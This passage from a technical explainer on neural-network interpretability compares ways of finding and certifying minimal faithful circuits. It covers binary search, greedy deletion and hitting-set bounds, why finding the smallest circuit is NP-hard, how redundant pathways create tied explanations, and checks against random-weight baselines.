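The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Components 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do 4 and 5, so the network's output always equals the second input. Here a circuit is faithful only if, with all other components set to zero, it gives the same output as the network on every input. The last column gives the number of faithfulness checks that each search would need on a network with 34 components.

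| Grade | Requirement | Example | Search | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | Binary search | 6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {1, 2, 3} | Repeated greedy passes | Up to 595 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more components breaks it | {2, 4} | One greedy pass, under an extra condition | 34 |
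| Cardinality-minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {1} | Hitting sets | Often thousands |

Quasi-minimality is so weak that the whole toy network satisfies it, even though component 6 does nothing. Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit by putting the components in a list and removing the first half. If the remaining circuit is faithful, the search removes more components, and otherwise it puts some back. It stops when removing the next component in the list would break the circuit. That component is necessary to the circuit, but the search does not show whether the others are.

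The circuit {1, 2, 3} is locally minimal because components 2 and 3 cancel each other, so removing only one of them makes the circuit unfaithful. Removing both leaves {1}, which is faithful, but a search that tests one removal at a time would never find it.

### When a larger circuit is less faithful

One greedy pass was enough for contrastive sets because freeing more features never makes it harder to change a decision. Circuits don't always behave this way. In the toy network, {1} is faithful but {1, 2} isn't. A single greedy pass is guaranteed to return a subset-minimal circuit only if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful.

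Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under three conditions. The circuit must be tested for both kinds of robustness at once, the region for patching must contain the region for inputs, and the components must be able to take their values in any combination. For example, if one component outputs 2 on some input in the patching region and another outputs 2 on a different input there, some input in that region must make both output 2.

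The last condition is hard to meet, because neurons in the same layer usually share their inputs. The fraud detector from an earlier section violates it, because its two units can never be active together. The paper doesn't show that its test networks meet the condition. Their greedy circuits are certified as faithful, but the proof that they are subset-minimal depends on this condition, which may not hold.

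The lower bound on circuit size also depends on monotonicity. The method uses the same hitting-set duality as for features, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. The search looks for blocking sets among single components, then pairs, then triples, and computes the smallest set that contains a member of each one found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than that set, so if the set is itself faithful, it is a smallest circuit.

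Without monotonicity, the method can give a wrong lower bound on circuit size. In the toy network, removing any one of components 1 to 5 from the full network changes its output, so the method would give a lower bound of five components, even though the circuit {1} is faithful.

Hadad and colleagues compared the three searches on the digit network, using 50 images and requiring both kinds of robustness. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, and greedy deletion sometimes reached the bound, which would prove that its circuit was as small as possible if faithfulness is monotonic. Binary search was the fastest but found the largest circuits. Greedy deletion took longer and found smaller ones. The hitting-set search was the slowest, and could need up to 6,579 queries per image even with blocking sets limited to three neurons. Hadad and colleagues ran 14 queries at a time, with a limit of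 30 seconds each.

The smallest blocking set is easier to certify because certifying it doesn't require monotonicity. If the verifier proves that no single component or pair breaks the network, the smallest blocking set has at least three members. This is the internal version of proving that a counterfactual changes as few features as possible. When components are ablated to zero on a single input, running the network once per set is enough, without a verifier. But the number of sets grows quickly with their size, and a network with 1,000 components has about 166 million triples.

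### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites Adolfi and colleagues for the result that searching for the minimal circuit is intractable. The museum problem shows why, even when the circuit only has to be faithful on one input. In the earlier network, each corridor's unit outputs 1 if both ends are unguarded. We can replace that network's junction features with units that output 1 to represent a guard. The network's output is the sum of the corridor units, which is 0 when every junction has a guard.

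The search for a circuit now covers only the guard units, and the corridor units stay in place. Ablating a guard unit to zero removes that guard, and the output stays at 0 only if every corridor still has a guard on at least one end. The smallest circuit is therefore the smallest set of guards that covers the museum, and finding that set is NP-hard.

Faithfulness is monotonic in this example, since adding a guard never uncovers a corridor. One greedy pass therefore gives a subset-minimal circuit, but as with features, that circuit can be much larger than the smallest faithful one. If ten corridors lead from a central hall to ten separate rooms, a pass that removes the hall's guard first has to keep a guard in every room, although one guard in the hall would have been enough.

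If the circuit has to be faithful over a region of inputs, checking a single candidate can also be NP-hard. Finding the smallest circuit then means finding the smallest set of components that works for every input in the region. Finding the smallest sufficient set of features is the same kind of problem, and for ReLU networks it is probably harder than NP-complete.

A binary search from Adolfi and colleagues can still find quasi-minimal circuits. The number of checks it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of components, so a network with a million components would need about 20. Each check takes a single run of the network if the circuit has to match it on only one input, but requires solving a much harder verification problem if the guarantee has to cover a region of inputs. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models and that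 transformers, the architecture behind language models, remain a major challenge.

### Two pathways and two smallest circuits

Even an unlimited verifier couldn't determine which smallest circuit is the right explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network has one binary input, X. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either pathway alone would be enough to make it so.

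When everything outside the circuit is ablated to zero, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output exactly, while the empty circuit fails whenever X is 1. {A} and {B} are therefore tied as the smallest circuits. Simplicity can't break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats them alike must rate them equally.

The tie matters in practice because someone who accepts {A} as the explanation might try to stop the behaviour by disabling A, but B would keep it going. Researchers have seen this in real networks, where ablating a component sometimes changes little because other pathways compensate.

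*The Dead Salmons* proposes asking more questions about the network, especially by intervening on single components. Suppose X is 0 and we set A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} doesn't contain A, so it wrongly predicts 0. If we set B to 1 instead, {A} makes the same error. Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly under every such intervention, so the richer test favours a circuit twice as large as the minimum.

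The patching test by Hadad and colleagues would also reject {A} and {B} here if the patched values could come from either input. With X at 0 and B patched to 1, the circuit {A} outputs 1 instead of 0. The test would not detect this failure if the region were too small to include both inputs.

Looking for the smallest blocking set breaks the tie in this example too, since both A and B must be ablated to stop the network from outputting 1. If Y were 1 only when A *and* B were both 1, the smallest circuit would be unique, {A, B}, but the smallest blocking sets, {A} and {B}, would be tied, because removing either component would be enough.

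In this small network, it's obvious which interventions distinguish the candidates. *The Dead Salmons* treats finding them in a large network as an open problem, because a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts. Khanzadeh and colleagues' method for choosing experiments could help when researchers already have a list of candidate models, though finding an experiment that separates them can be hard.

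*The Dead Salmons* argues that someone who believes a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not we can identify it, still needs evidence that singles that algorithm out. When the evidence can't separate the candidates, the paper recommends giving up on a unique explanation and reporting that either pathway is enough, much as a solver might list every tied counterfactual.

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard statistical analysis showed brain activity that seemed to be a response to the photographs. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because circuit discovery and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Certification wouldn't prevent this, because a random network also has a smallest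 faithful circuit, which a verifier could certify.

The paper suggests running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. It tests this on classifiers that predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activity of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers did better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than the same classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

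One could compare the certified size of a circuit in the trained network with the sizes of circuits in 20 random copies, the smallest round number that allows a result at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each circuit took about ten minutes, as in the original digit network, this would take about three and a half hours for each set of images.
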